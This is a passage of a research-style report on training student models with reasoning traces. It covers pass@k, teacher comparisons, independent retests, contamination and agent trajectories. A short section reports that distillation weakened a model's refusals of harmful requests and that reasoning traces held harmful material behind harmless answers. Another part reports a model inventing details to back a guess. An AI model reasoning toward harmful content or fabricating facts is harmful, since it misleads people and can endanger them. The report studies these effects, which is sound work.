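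Similarly, a trace with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps and only one mistake. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated this part of the experiment on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, answer 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each, then trained students on either the 22,222 correct answers or the 25,778 wrong ones. Across several Qwen and Llama students, training on wrong answers improved mathematics performance 95% as much as training on correct ones. The wrong answers probably came from harder questions on average, which may have partly offset their errors.

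The students didn't simply memorise the mistakes. When Yu and colleagues retested Qwen3-4B-Base on the questions whose wrong solutions it had trained on, its accuracy had risen from 13% to 35%. But *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation on medical questions improved a student's answers while making its written reasoning less accurate, even when the final answer was right.

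### Solving more reliably or solving new problems

A higher pass@1 can mean that the student solves the same problems more often, or that it solves problems the base could not. Researchers separate the two by also measuring pass@k for a large k. Suppose a test has three problems, and a base and two students have these invented chances of solving each one in a single attempt:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
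|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% | 66% |
| Student A | 90% | 0.2% | 0% | 30% | 47% |
| Student B | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 100% |

Both students have the same pass@1, well above the base's. Student A has become more reliable on the easy problem but worse on the harder one, problem 2. It has only a 40% chance of solving problem 2 at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.998²⁵⁶), so its pass@256 is below the base's. Student B can solve a problem that the base never solves.

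Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this test to compare RL with distillation. The models trained by RL resembled student A: they beat their bases at small k and fell behind at large k. DeepSeek's 7B distilled student resembled student B and stayed ahead of its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, throughout. (The finding on RL is in dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL did extend what a model could solve.)

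Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to find out why distillation did better. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base of DeepSeek's smallest student, and had it attempt each of the 7,500 MATH training questions 256 times. They wanted to pass on the teacher's way of reasoning without any new knowledge, so they discarded the questions the base model never solved. For each of the others, they collected up to four correct QwQ-32B traces, and they trained the base model on those.

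This student's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base disappeared as the number of attempts per problem grew. It never solved seven of the 18 problems that the base had solved only one to four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000 examples, missed only two of the 18 and improved on problems of every difficulty. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student had a pass@256 of 70.0% (21 of 30 problems), compared with 56.7% (17 problems) for the base. Doubling the base's attempts to 512 did not raise its score.

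Distillation therefore added capability, in this sense, with DeepSeek's large dataset but not with traces for problems the base could already solve. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation adds capability only when it brings new knowledge, but their experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest. The base had solved 97.2% of the training questions at least once, so discarding the rest barely changed the set. The two students also had different teachers and questions of different difficulty and range, and DeepSeek's student trained on more than 25 times as many examples. Any of these differences could explain the result. A better test would train the same base on equal numbers of traces for problems it can already solve and problems it cannot.

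Pass@k can underestimate or overestimate what a model can solve. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a small chance of success on each attempt, up to about 1.2% at 95% confidence. Guessing can also inflate the score, since 256 independent blind guesses at an AIME problem would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for five of the six clear cases, so lucky guesses account for some successes but not most. Guessing matters much less in coding tests, because a working program is hard to guess.

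### DeepSeek-R1 against gpt-oss-120b

If students copy a way of working, their teacher's way of working should matter. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (April 2026), Li, Xi and colleagues compared two teachers, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both teachers solved the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct traces. They trained four models on each teacher's traces and averaged the scores over five mathematics tests.

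| Base | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 | 21.0 |

The gpt-oss-120b traces generalised better than R1's for all four students. Neither training for longer nor allowing longer answers closed the gap. The 5-point lead on the Qwen models is more believable than the 21-point lead on Llama, because something besides R1's style may have lowered the Llama student's score. The Llama student trained on R1's traces scored only 20% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's own student from the same base, trained on traces from an earlier version of R1, scored 50%.

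The better traces, from gpt-oss-120b, were also harder to fit. Training loss settled at about 0.6 on them, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's. R1's text contains more routine tokens, such as the digits of a simple sum. The student soon predicts these almost perfectly, which lowers the average loss. On words that steer the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus", the losses were closer, at 1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss-120b. A low loss can therefore mean that the student has less to learn from a trace.

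Li, Xi and colleagues had another model label each step of the teachers' reasoning. R1 spent 33% of its steps proposing new ideas and 62% on deduction, compared with 23% and 75% for gpt-oss-120b. R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. The students picked up these patterns. On AIME problems, the Qwen3-8B student trained on R1's traces jumped between ideas more than the one trained on gpt-oss-120b's, and sometimes returned to a dead end it had already explored.

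The researchers then removed the R1 traces with the highest share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". The best cut-off raised the average by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Qwen3-8B under the standard length limit. Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the scores by 5 and 3 points, respectively, so the benefit came from less branching rather than shorter traces. But the gains are less than half the gap between the teachers, so most of R1's disadvantage remains unexplained.

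Randomly deleting 10% of the steps did little harm to R1's traces but clearly more to gpt-oss-120b's. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that cutting whole stretches of a trace can make training more effective. These findings qualify the earlier result on deleted steps. A student needs a coherent sequence but can learn without many of R1's detours.

Yang, Lai and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their comparison of 11 teachers, which used a hundredth as many problems. As with DASD, more data may have made up for a poor match between gpt-oss-120b and its students, though neither team tested this.

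### Small students, long traces and strong teachers

The match between teacher and student matters most for the smallest models. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to the MATH training questions. They compared training on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared training on ordinary solutions from a 72B model with training on those from a 3B model. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' averages over five mathematics tests.

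| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Training on long traces worked worse than training on short solutions for students with up to 3B parameters, but far better for the 32B student. Llama students followed the same pattern. Teacher size made a clear difference only for the very smallest students, while those at 1.5B and 3B did about equally well with either teacher.

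Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a long trace. In support, they found that training on long traces lowered the score of a 1.5B mathematics specialist much less than that of a general model of the same size. Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

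*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well small models can follow a teacher by giving Qwen3 students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and having them finish it. The 0.6B student succeeded 71% of the time on average, and the 4B student 92%. A student that can't continue from a good start is unlikely to learn much from the rest of the trace.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, used the same idea to make better training data. Training on R1's full traces for the s1K questions raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, only from 47.5 to 48.3. When the model instead completed the openings of R1's traces itself and was trained on the correct results, its average reached 51.1. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model on traces it wrote itself improved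 it more than training it on R1's.

None of this establishes a firm minimum size for a useful student. Li, Yue and colleagues used only 7,500 questions, but NVIDIA trained a 1.5B student on 5 million examples, and it solved more than half of AIME 2024.

### Ability drawn out and ability added

The strongest evidence that traces draw out existing ability comes from giving the base model more attempts. Li, Cao and colleagues let several models answer olympiad problems repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Given between 2 and 16 attempts per problem, the models scored as well before training on 17,000 R1 traces as they did in one attempt afterward. A student may be making those extra attempts within a single trace. In the experiment with damaged traces, the base model wrote 825 tokens per AIME answer, and the student trained on unaltered traces wrote 15,902, about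 19 times as many. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models scored higher than their base models because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, even though a smaller share of those solutions were correct.

Kim and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions raised its score on new problems by less than a point. Training it on solutions from a version of the same model that had been through RL raised its score by 12 points, from 62.6% to 74.2%. The RL model had learned only from its own attempts and a check on the answers, so a large gain in pass@1 doesn't require knowledge from a stronger model.

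Li, Cao and colleagues also point out that the 32B student improved as much when the number of parameters they trained was less than 5% of its total. They take this as a sign that it was learning structure rather than facts. This is weak evidence, since 5% of 32 billion is 1.6 billion parameters, enough to store a great many facts.

The best evidence that training on traces adds ability is that extra attempts did not let the base models of DeepSeek's students catch up with them in pass@k. Llama-3.1-8B may be another case. It solved fewer than 10% of the olympiad problems in eight attempts, and training on 17,000 traces barely improved it, as one would expect if it had little ability to draw out. Yet after DeepSeek trained the same model on 800,000 examples, it solved half of AIME 2024. Either the larger set added ability, or the model needed far more examples to draw out ability it already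 had. Comparing the base and the student on pass@k at large k would help show which.

LIMO hypothesizes that a knowledgeable base model needs only a few demonstrations, which fits the results from small datasets better than those from large ones. The most plausible interpretation is that a thousand traces mostly make a strong base model more reliable, while hundreds of thousands can also enable it to solve problems it couldn't before.

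Training on traces can create a new risk for a developer even if it only makes an existing ability more reliable. A base model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt worked, but a student that succeeds half the time is useful. Testing the base model with hundreds of attempts before release would reveal some of this hidden ability. It would have missed some for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose distilled student could solve four more AIME 2025 problems than the base model solved in 512 attempts.

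## Retests: which gains hold and what is lost

Most of the scores so far come from the people who trained the students, and they chose the tests and the settings. Independent retests give a better idea of whether a gain lasts. The large gains from reasoning traces have held up well on problems written after the training. However, further training can stop a student from reasoning at all, and newer small models have overtaken several of the students.

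### How much of a gain could be noise

A single answer is right or wrong, so if a model has a chance p of solving a problem, its score on that problem has a variance of p(1 − p). Over n problems, the standard error of the average is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

At 50% accuracy, a single run on the 30 AIME problems from one year has a standard error of about 9 points. For the difference between two models with one run each, the standard error is √2 times as large, or about 13 points, which gives a 95% range of about 25 points either way. Using 25 points as the threshold for a real difference is cautious, because both models are tested on the same problems and some of the error cancels out.

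Several gains reported in earlier sections are below the threshold. Budget forcing added 7 points to s1's AIME 2024 score, and careful selection of the thousand examples beat random selection by 13. The 23 points s1 gained from training are also just below the threshold, but Wu and colleagues averaged 16 runs and found a gain of about 40 points from training on R1's traces for the same questions. The gains for DeepSeek's 7B student (39 points above Alibaba's own version), LIMO (47) and NVIDIA's 7B student (70) are all well above the threshold.

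Averaging many runs removes only part of the error. If a model always solves 15 of a test's 30 problems and never solves the other 15, it will score exactly 50% every time, but its score might differ on another set of 30 problems.

Scores also vary with how a test is run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* varied the settings one at a time. Changing the temperature moved some models' average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. With the same settings, the DeepSeek 7B student's score on AIME 2024 varied by 6 points across the hardware of five computing clusters. Two standard testing programs gave the 7B version of s1.1 scores of 22.2% and 17.7%, but both gave DeepSeek's 1.5B student 26.6%.

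Developers don't agree on these settings. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged 64 runs, while the first version of LIMO always chose the most probable token and ran once. A difference of a few points between two papers' scores therefore means little. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on small tests, with temperature and top-p tuned for each model.

### Distillation and RL on a new exam

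The same researchers retested many models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with one set-up, averaging ten runs. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released its student models. The table shows the change in each model's score from its starting point, with both measured in the same retest.

| Model | Starting point | Training | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
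| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | traces | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | traces | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | traces | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | traces | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | traces | 40.7 | 33.7 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 7.3 | 0.1 |
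| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | 8.3 | 8.0 |

(OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker2-7B are the students that the OpenThoughts team trained on its first two datasets.)

The students trained on traces kept nearly all of their gains on the new exam, and s1.1-7B gained more on it than on the old one. This is good evidence that they had not only memorised published problems. Two of the RL models, LIMR and Oat-Zero, lost their whole gain. The researchers conclude that current RL methods are prone to overfitting, meaning they improve a model more on familiar tests than in general. But Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR kept their gains, so this is not true of all RL.

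The comparison also somewhat favors distillation over RL. The retest limited models built on Qwen2.5-Math to 4,096 tokens, the length Alibaba had designed them for, while the distilled students could generate up to 32,768. Some of DeepSeek's advantage in the table therefore comes from longer answers.

RL on top of distillation mostly added little. Of the nine retested RL versions of DeepSeek's 1.5B student, only DeepScaleR showed a clear improvement across the tests. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their three models, but in the retest those models scored 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points above the distilled student on AIME 2024.

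A student model can also improve on AIME while getting worse on other mathematics tests. OpenThinker2-7B scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.5% for OpenThinker-7B, but it scored lower on MATH-500 (81.6% against 88.3%) and on a set of olympiad problems (46.9% against 55.6%). The researchers suspect that the OpenThoughts team chose data that suited the tests it planned to report. The scoring may instead have misread some answers, since most of MATH-500 should be easy for a model that solves half of AIME.

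### Competitions held after the students' release

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It also checks older exams for contamination by comparing models with people. If people at a given percentile found the 2024 exam a little easier than the 2025 one, a model's score should differ by a similar amount. Most models did better on AIME 2024 than this predicts, by a margin of 10 to 20%. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition, which suggests that AIME 2024 problems had entered many models' training data.

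QwQ-32B-Preview, which DeepSeek compared with its 32B student, had by far the largest excess, so the comparison probably made the student's lead look too small.

For DeepSeek's models, the new competitions can be compared with the AIME 2024 scores that the company reported:

| Model | AIME 2024, DeepSeek's measurement | Average over 2025 competitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 64.9 | −14.9 |
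| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 55.5 | −17.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 54.0 | −16.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 51.0 | −18.7 |

All four scores fell, partly because some of the new competitions were harder than AIME. But the students' scores fell only 1 to 4 points more than their teacher's, so there is little sign that distilled ability carries over less well to new competitions. The 14B student matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, which scored 50.8%.

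Balunovic and colleagues give these averages a 95% range of about 4 points either way. That range is too narrow for predicting scores on other problems, because they collected four answers to each problem and counted those answers as independent. Even new exams can contain problems similar to ones already online. The researchers found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, though most were among the easier ones.

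These competitions grade only the final answer, and a model can find the right number without being able to prove that it is correct. On the 2025 US olympiad, where human graders mark full proofs, R1 earned 2 of 42 points. The evaluation did not include the distilled students, but R1's traces are unlikely to be good examples of proof-writing.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a larger retest from August 2026, includes more recent student models. It had 20 model configurations answer 120 problems 80 times each, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two other 2025 competitions. DeepSeek's 1.5B student averaged 25.3%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, trained with the third OpenThoughts dataset's recipe, averaged 43.4%, so the improvement from better data also holds in an independent test.

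NVIDIA's 1.5B student averaged 40.7%, slightly less than OpenThinker3-1.5B, although NVIDIA trained it on several times as many examples. The test cut off each answer at 32,768 tokens, about half the length NVIDIA trained for, which may have lowered its score. The same paper also used AIME 2026 and other recent competitions, but only to test Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, neither of which is a retrofit.

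### Transfer to other subjects

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* tested models on two broad benchmarks to see whether training on mathematics, code and science helps elsewhere. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and history. BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions in 23 tasks, many of them puzzles in logic or language. All the students below started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

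| Model | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 64.2 | 41.5 |
| LIMO | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 66.6 | 75.3 |

(Bespoke-Stratos-32B is a student trained on about 17,000 of R1's traces.)

On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on stored knowledge, training on the traces brought no benefit. On BIG-Bench Hard, three of the students gained 18 or 19 points, even though LIMO's training data covered only mathematics. These gains would be strong evidence of transfer if the scores were reliable.

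With this many questions, chance variation is well under a point, but errors in extracting answers can shift scores far more. The scoring program marks a BIG-Bench Hard response wrong if it can't find an answer. DeepSeek's 7B student scored 6.7% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would earn about 10%, so the program must have missed many of its answers. A similar fault could explain why s1.1 lost 15 points on BIG-Bench Hard while LIMO, trained from the same base on about as many examples, gained 18. Such a fault could also have lowered the base model's score, which would exaggerate the gains. Some transfer to logic puzzles is likely, but the table can't show how much.

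### Facts and longer thinking

A student trained on traces thinks for longer, which usually helps with mathematics but not with recalling facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA, without internet access in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". They varied how long the models thought, using s1's method of adding "Wait" for DeepSeek's 7B and 14B Qwen students and its 8B Llama student.

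Longer thinking did not reliably raise accuracy. The three students' scores rose and fell with no consistent trend, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored almost the same when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

The share of questions answered wrongly often rose. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, it was 25 points higher at high reasoning effort than at low, and 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort. In one trace, the model guessed "maybe in 2005", invented details that supported the guess, and then became fairly sure of it.

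By contrast, the share of wrong answers that DeepSeek's 14B student gave on SimpleQA fell by more than 12 percentage points as its average thinking grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. But in 89% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the student had declined to answer rather than answered correctly. Even after this drop, it gave more wrong answers than DeepSeek's smaller Llama student.

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with information theory. Take a fact that nobody can work out from general principles, such as an obscure person's birthday. Call the fact A, the model's weights W and its output Y. The output can depend on the fact only through the weights, so by a standard result:

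I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; W)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Thinking longer changes Y but not W, so it can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain. Under the inequality, more thinking can still help a model retrieve a fact it has stored. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often couldn't finish at the lower budget.

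The experiment compares short thinking with long thinking, not a base model with its student. Distillation changes the weights, so the inequality does not limit it. But traces about mathematics contain few facts about people or places, and Huang and colleagues found that a student's SimpleQA score hardly changed after training on o1's solutions. On current evidence, training on reasoning traces improves a model's problem solving much more than its factual recall.

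### Refusals of harmful requests

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was less safe than the original, which Meta had trained to decline harmful requests. DeepSeek's other five students started from models that had only been pretrained, which had no trained refusals to lose. The paper also found that R1 models' reasoning raised more safety concerns than their final answers, so a harmless answer can follow a trace that contains harmful material.

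*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024) showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. So if a model refuses less after training on reasoning traces, the content of the traces is not necessarily the cause.

Suitable training can restore some of the lost safety. *SafeChain* (2025) built a set of safety examples with reasoning traces and fine-tuned two reasoning models on it. The models became safer and kept their performance on mathematics and code. This helps developers who want a safe student model, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave the safety examples out.

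### Longer answers than necessary

Retrofits make each answer take more compute. In the experiment with damaged traces, training on the undamaged traces made the average AIME answer about 19 times as long. Some of that length is useful, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that longer answers were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. This was true even among answers that finished well before the length limit. The pattern doesn't prove that length causes mistakes, because hard problems lead to both long answers and wrong ones.

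Better evidence of waste comes from a student model whose developers shortened its answers. The NovaSky team trained Sky-T1-32B-Preview on about 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained it further to prefer the shortest of its correct solutions to the longest. NovaSky said the resulting model, Sky-T1-32B-Flash, halved the cost of reasoning without losing accuracy.

The broad retest in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* also showed no accuracy benefit from longer answers, at least on two benchmarks. The two versions scored 59.5% and 60.3% on MMLU-Pro, and 79.7% and 79.1% on BIG-Bench Hard.

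### When further training removes the trace

People often fine-tune an open model again for their own task, usually on questions paired with plain answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied what this does to models that reason. Two of their four models, DeepSeek's 8B Llama student and NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, were retrofits. The other two, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, came from their developers as reasoning models.

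The researchers trained each model for three passes on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no reasoning trace. During training, they repeatedly tested it on chemistry, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and on EvalPlus (programming), using 256 questions from each. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty, and could be separated from the answer, even if its reasoning was wrong.

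Plain answers for a reasoning model can leave out the reasoning section or include an empty one. This choice made a large difference for the Llama student. The table shows the percentage of answers that still had a valid trace at the end.

| Model | Reasoning section in training data | Chemistry | GSM8K | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama-8B student | left out | 0 | 58 | 69 |
| DeepSeek's Llama-8B student | empty | 71 | 100 | 93 |
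| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | either | 0 | about 100 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | empty | 0 | 60 | – |
| Olmo-3-7B | left out | about 60 | 45 | – |
| Olmo-3-7B | empty | about 60 | 80 | – |

(A dash means that the researchers' account gives no separate figure.)

Twist and colleagues call this loss reasoning-trace collapse, and an ordinary test can miss it. NVIDIA's student and Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning about chemistry altogether, but their chemistry scores rose to between 50% and 57% because they were learning the new task in other ways.

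Qwen3-8B kept its ability to reason but used it less often. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 80%, and only 60% of its answers had a valid trace. Those answers were right 98% of the time, which accounts for about 59 of the 80 points. The remaining 21 points came from the other 40% of answers, so the model was right only about half the time without a valid trace.

The SFT loss trains the model to skip its reasoning when training examples contain an empty reasoning section, because the loss on these examples is lowest if the model opens the section and closes it at once. One remedy is loss masking, which excludes the empty section's tokens from the loss, so the model still learns from the answer but isn't trained to leave the section empty.

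With masking, NVIDIA's student and Qwen3-8B still often produced valid traces on GSM8K and EvalPlus. The Llama student produced valid traces in 54% or 62% of its chemistry answers, depending on the version, compared with none without masking. However, its accuracy on GSM8K fell, even when its traces were valid.

The researchers also tried distillation as a remedy, adding reasoning traces written by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to the chemistry answers. This kept nearly all of the Llama student's traces valid on all three tests. It failed on Olmo-3-7B, which produced valid traces for only 22% of GSM8K problems, mostly because it left traces unfinished.

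The main experiment used one training set, four small models and a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. The same effect appeared in additional runs with Qwen3-14B, and with Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics or code. The researchers did not test how easily a collapsed model could recover.

The collapse offers little protection to a developer deciding whether to release weights, because it mainly affects people who fine-tune carelessly. Anyone who wants to keep the reasoning can mask the loss, add traces to the new data, or go back to a saved copy of the student. Further training can also improve the student. Wu and colleagues raised the AIME 2025 score of DeepSeek's 32B student by 20 points with a thousand new traces.

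### How long a student stays useful

Better models can make a student obsolete. The 120-problem retest in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* compares students with reasoning models from larger developers.

| Model | Average of 80 attempts | Solved at least once in 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 75.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 66.6 | 87.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 64.0 | 90.8 |
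| OpenThinker2-32B | 59.8 | 82.5 |
| LIMO, second version (32B) | 53.5 | 82.5 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 43.4 | 75.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.3 | 64.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 18.4 | 54.2 |

Alibaba's 4B model from August 2025 beat both of the 32B students with an eighth as many parameters. After that, someone choosing an open model for mathematics would have had little reason to pick either student. Part of the Qwen3 family's strength comes from distillation that Alibaba did before release, so the newer models are not evidence against the method.

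Being overtaken by a better open model matters less for safety. If a developer has judged a level of capability dangerous, a student that reaches it stays at that level whatever other models are available. A better open model adds another route to the same capability, and may reduce the extra harm that the older student makes possible. The base model can also improve again with new traces, as Qwen2.5-7B did with successive sets, and newer teachers can supply more.

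## Agent tasks: teachers of 2026 and Qwen3 models of 2025

The first retrofits taught reasoning to models that had little of it. Most strong open models now reason at release, and many people want them for agent tasks, in which a model uses software to complete a job over many steps. A model can be good at mathematics and still fail at agent tasks, as OpenThinker3-7B's near-zero agent scores show. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 are a good test of whether a teacher can still improve a reasoning model much, because they already solved hard mathematics problems but did poorly as agents.

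### What an agent trajectory contains

An agent trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. In each turn the model reasons, sometimes adds a sentence of commentary, and then gives a command or a few lines of code. A program called a harness runs the command or code and returns the result for the model's next turn. For example, to find the most popular of the artists someone follows on Spotify, an agent has to look up the app's functions, find the password, log in, request the list of artists and compare their follower counts.

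Unlike a mathematics solution, which the teacher writes alone, an agent trajectory includes output from the software, so researchers compute the SFT loss only on the teacher's turns. Mistakes also do more damage in agent tasks, because a wrong command changes what the model sees next. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error completes a 17-step job 42% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 84%. Real agents do recover from some errors, but a student trained only on runs in which the teacher made few or no errors gets little practice at recovering.

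AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Spotify, Venmo and Gmail, with accounts for about 100 invented users. Its 750 tasks each need an average of 1.8 apps and 9.8 calls to the apps' functions, according to *ProST* (2025). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real, human-validated GitHub issues from Python projects. For each issue, the agent has to change the project's code so that its tests pass.

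### Large sets of trajectories from open teachers

*OpenThoughts-Agent* fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from a teacher, the open-weight model GLM-4.7. The student's score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It also improved on all five benchmarks held out of the experiments that guided the choice of data, including by 4 points on a coding test and 41 points on a set of medical-record tasks.

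Direct RL failed on the smaller Qwen3-8B, which solved 5.3% of a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified before RL and 1.0% after it. After training on a teacher's trajectories, the same model solved 23.7%, and RL then raised its score to 35.7%. This fits the earlier point that RL provides little training signal when a model almost never succeeds.

*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) used about 207,000 trajectories from two open teachers. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, rose from 22% on SWE-bench Verified to between 52% and 55%, depending on the harness. A version that Alibaba had already specialised for coding rose from 51.6% to 61.7%, so the gain was much smaller where the developer had already done similar training. Adding failed attempts to the successful ones raised a student's score from 55.3% to 58.1%, just as wrong answers had been worth keeping in mathematics.

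### GPT-5.6 Luna as a teacher

The strongest teachers are closed models, whose providers hide the reasoning and return at most a summary. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested whether a student could learn without the hidden reasoning. It used a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and an open one, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

The smaller student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which the paper calls Qwen3-4B. Alibaba released it in early August 2025 (Willison, 2025), about three months after the original Qwen3 models. The larger student, Qwen3-32B, is one of those original models, which Vultr's *Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507* page dates to 28 April 2025.

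The researchers compared three kinds of training text: the teacher's full reasoning with its actions, the actions alone, and the actions with short summaries of the reasoning. The first kind was possible only with the open teacher. In every case the student could reason freely when tested.

| Training | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 32B | SWE-bench, 4B | SWE-bench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
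| Qwen3.6-27B, full reasoning | 29.2 | 27.8 | 3.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, actions only | 17.9 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, actions and summaries | 34.5 | 29.8 | 15.1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, actions only | 35.1 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, actions and summaries | 48.2 | 59.1 | 27.8 | 35.2 |

With Luna as the teacher, the 4B model solved 81 of AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks, up from about 12. The 95% range for this gain is 32 to 50 percentage points, so noise can't explain it. Each teacher attempted 90 practice tasks three times, which produced only 270 trajectories for training. None of the practice tasks was in the test.

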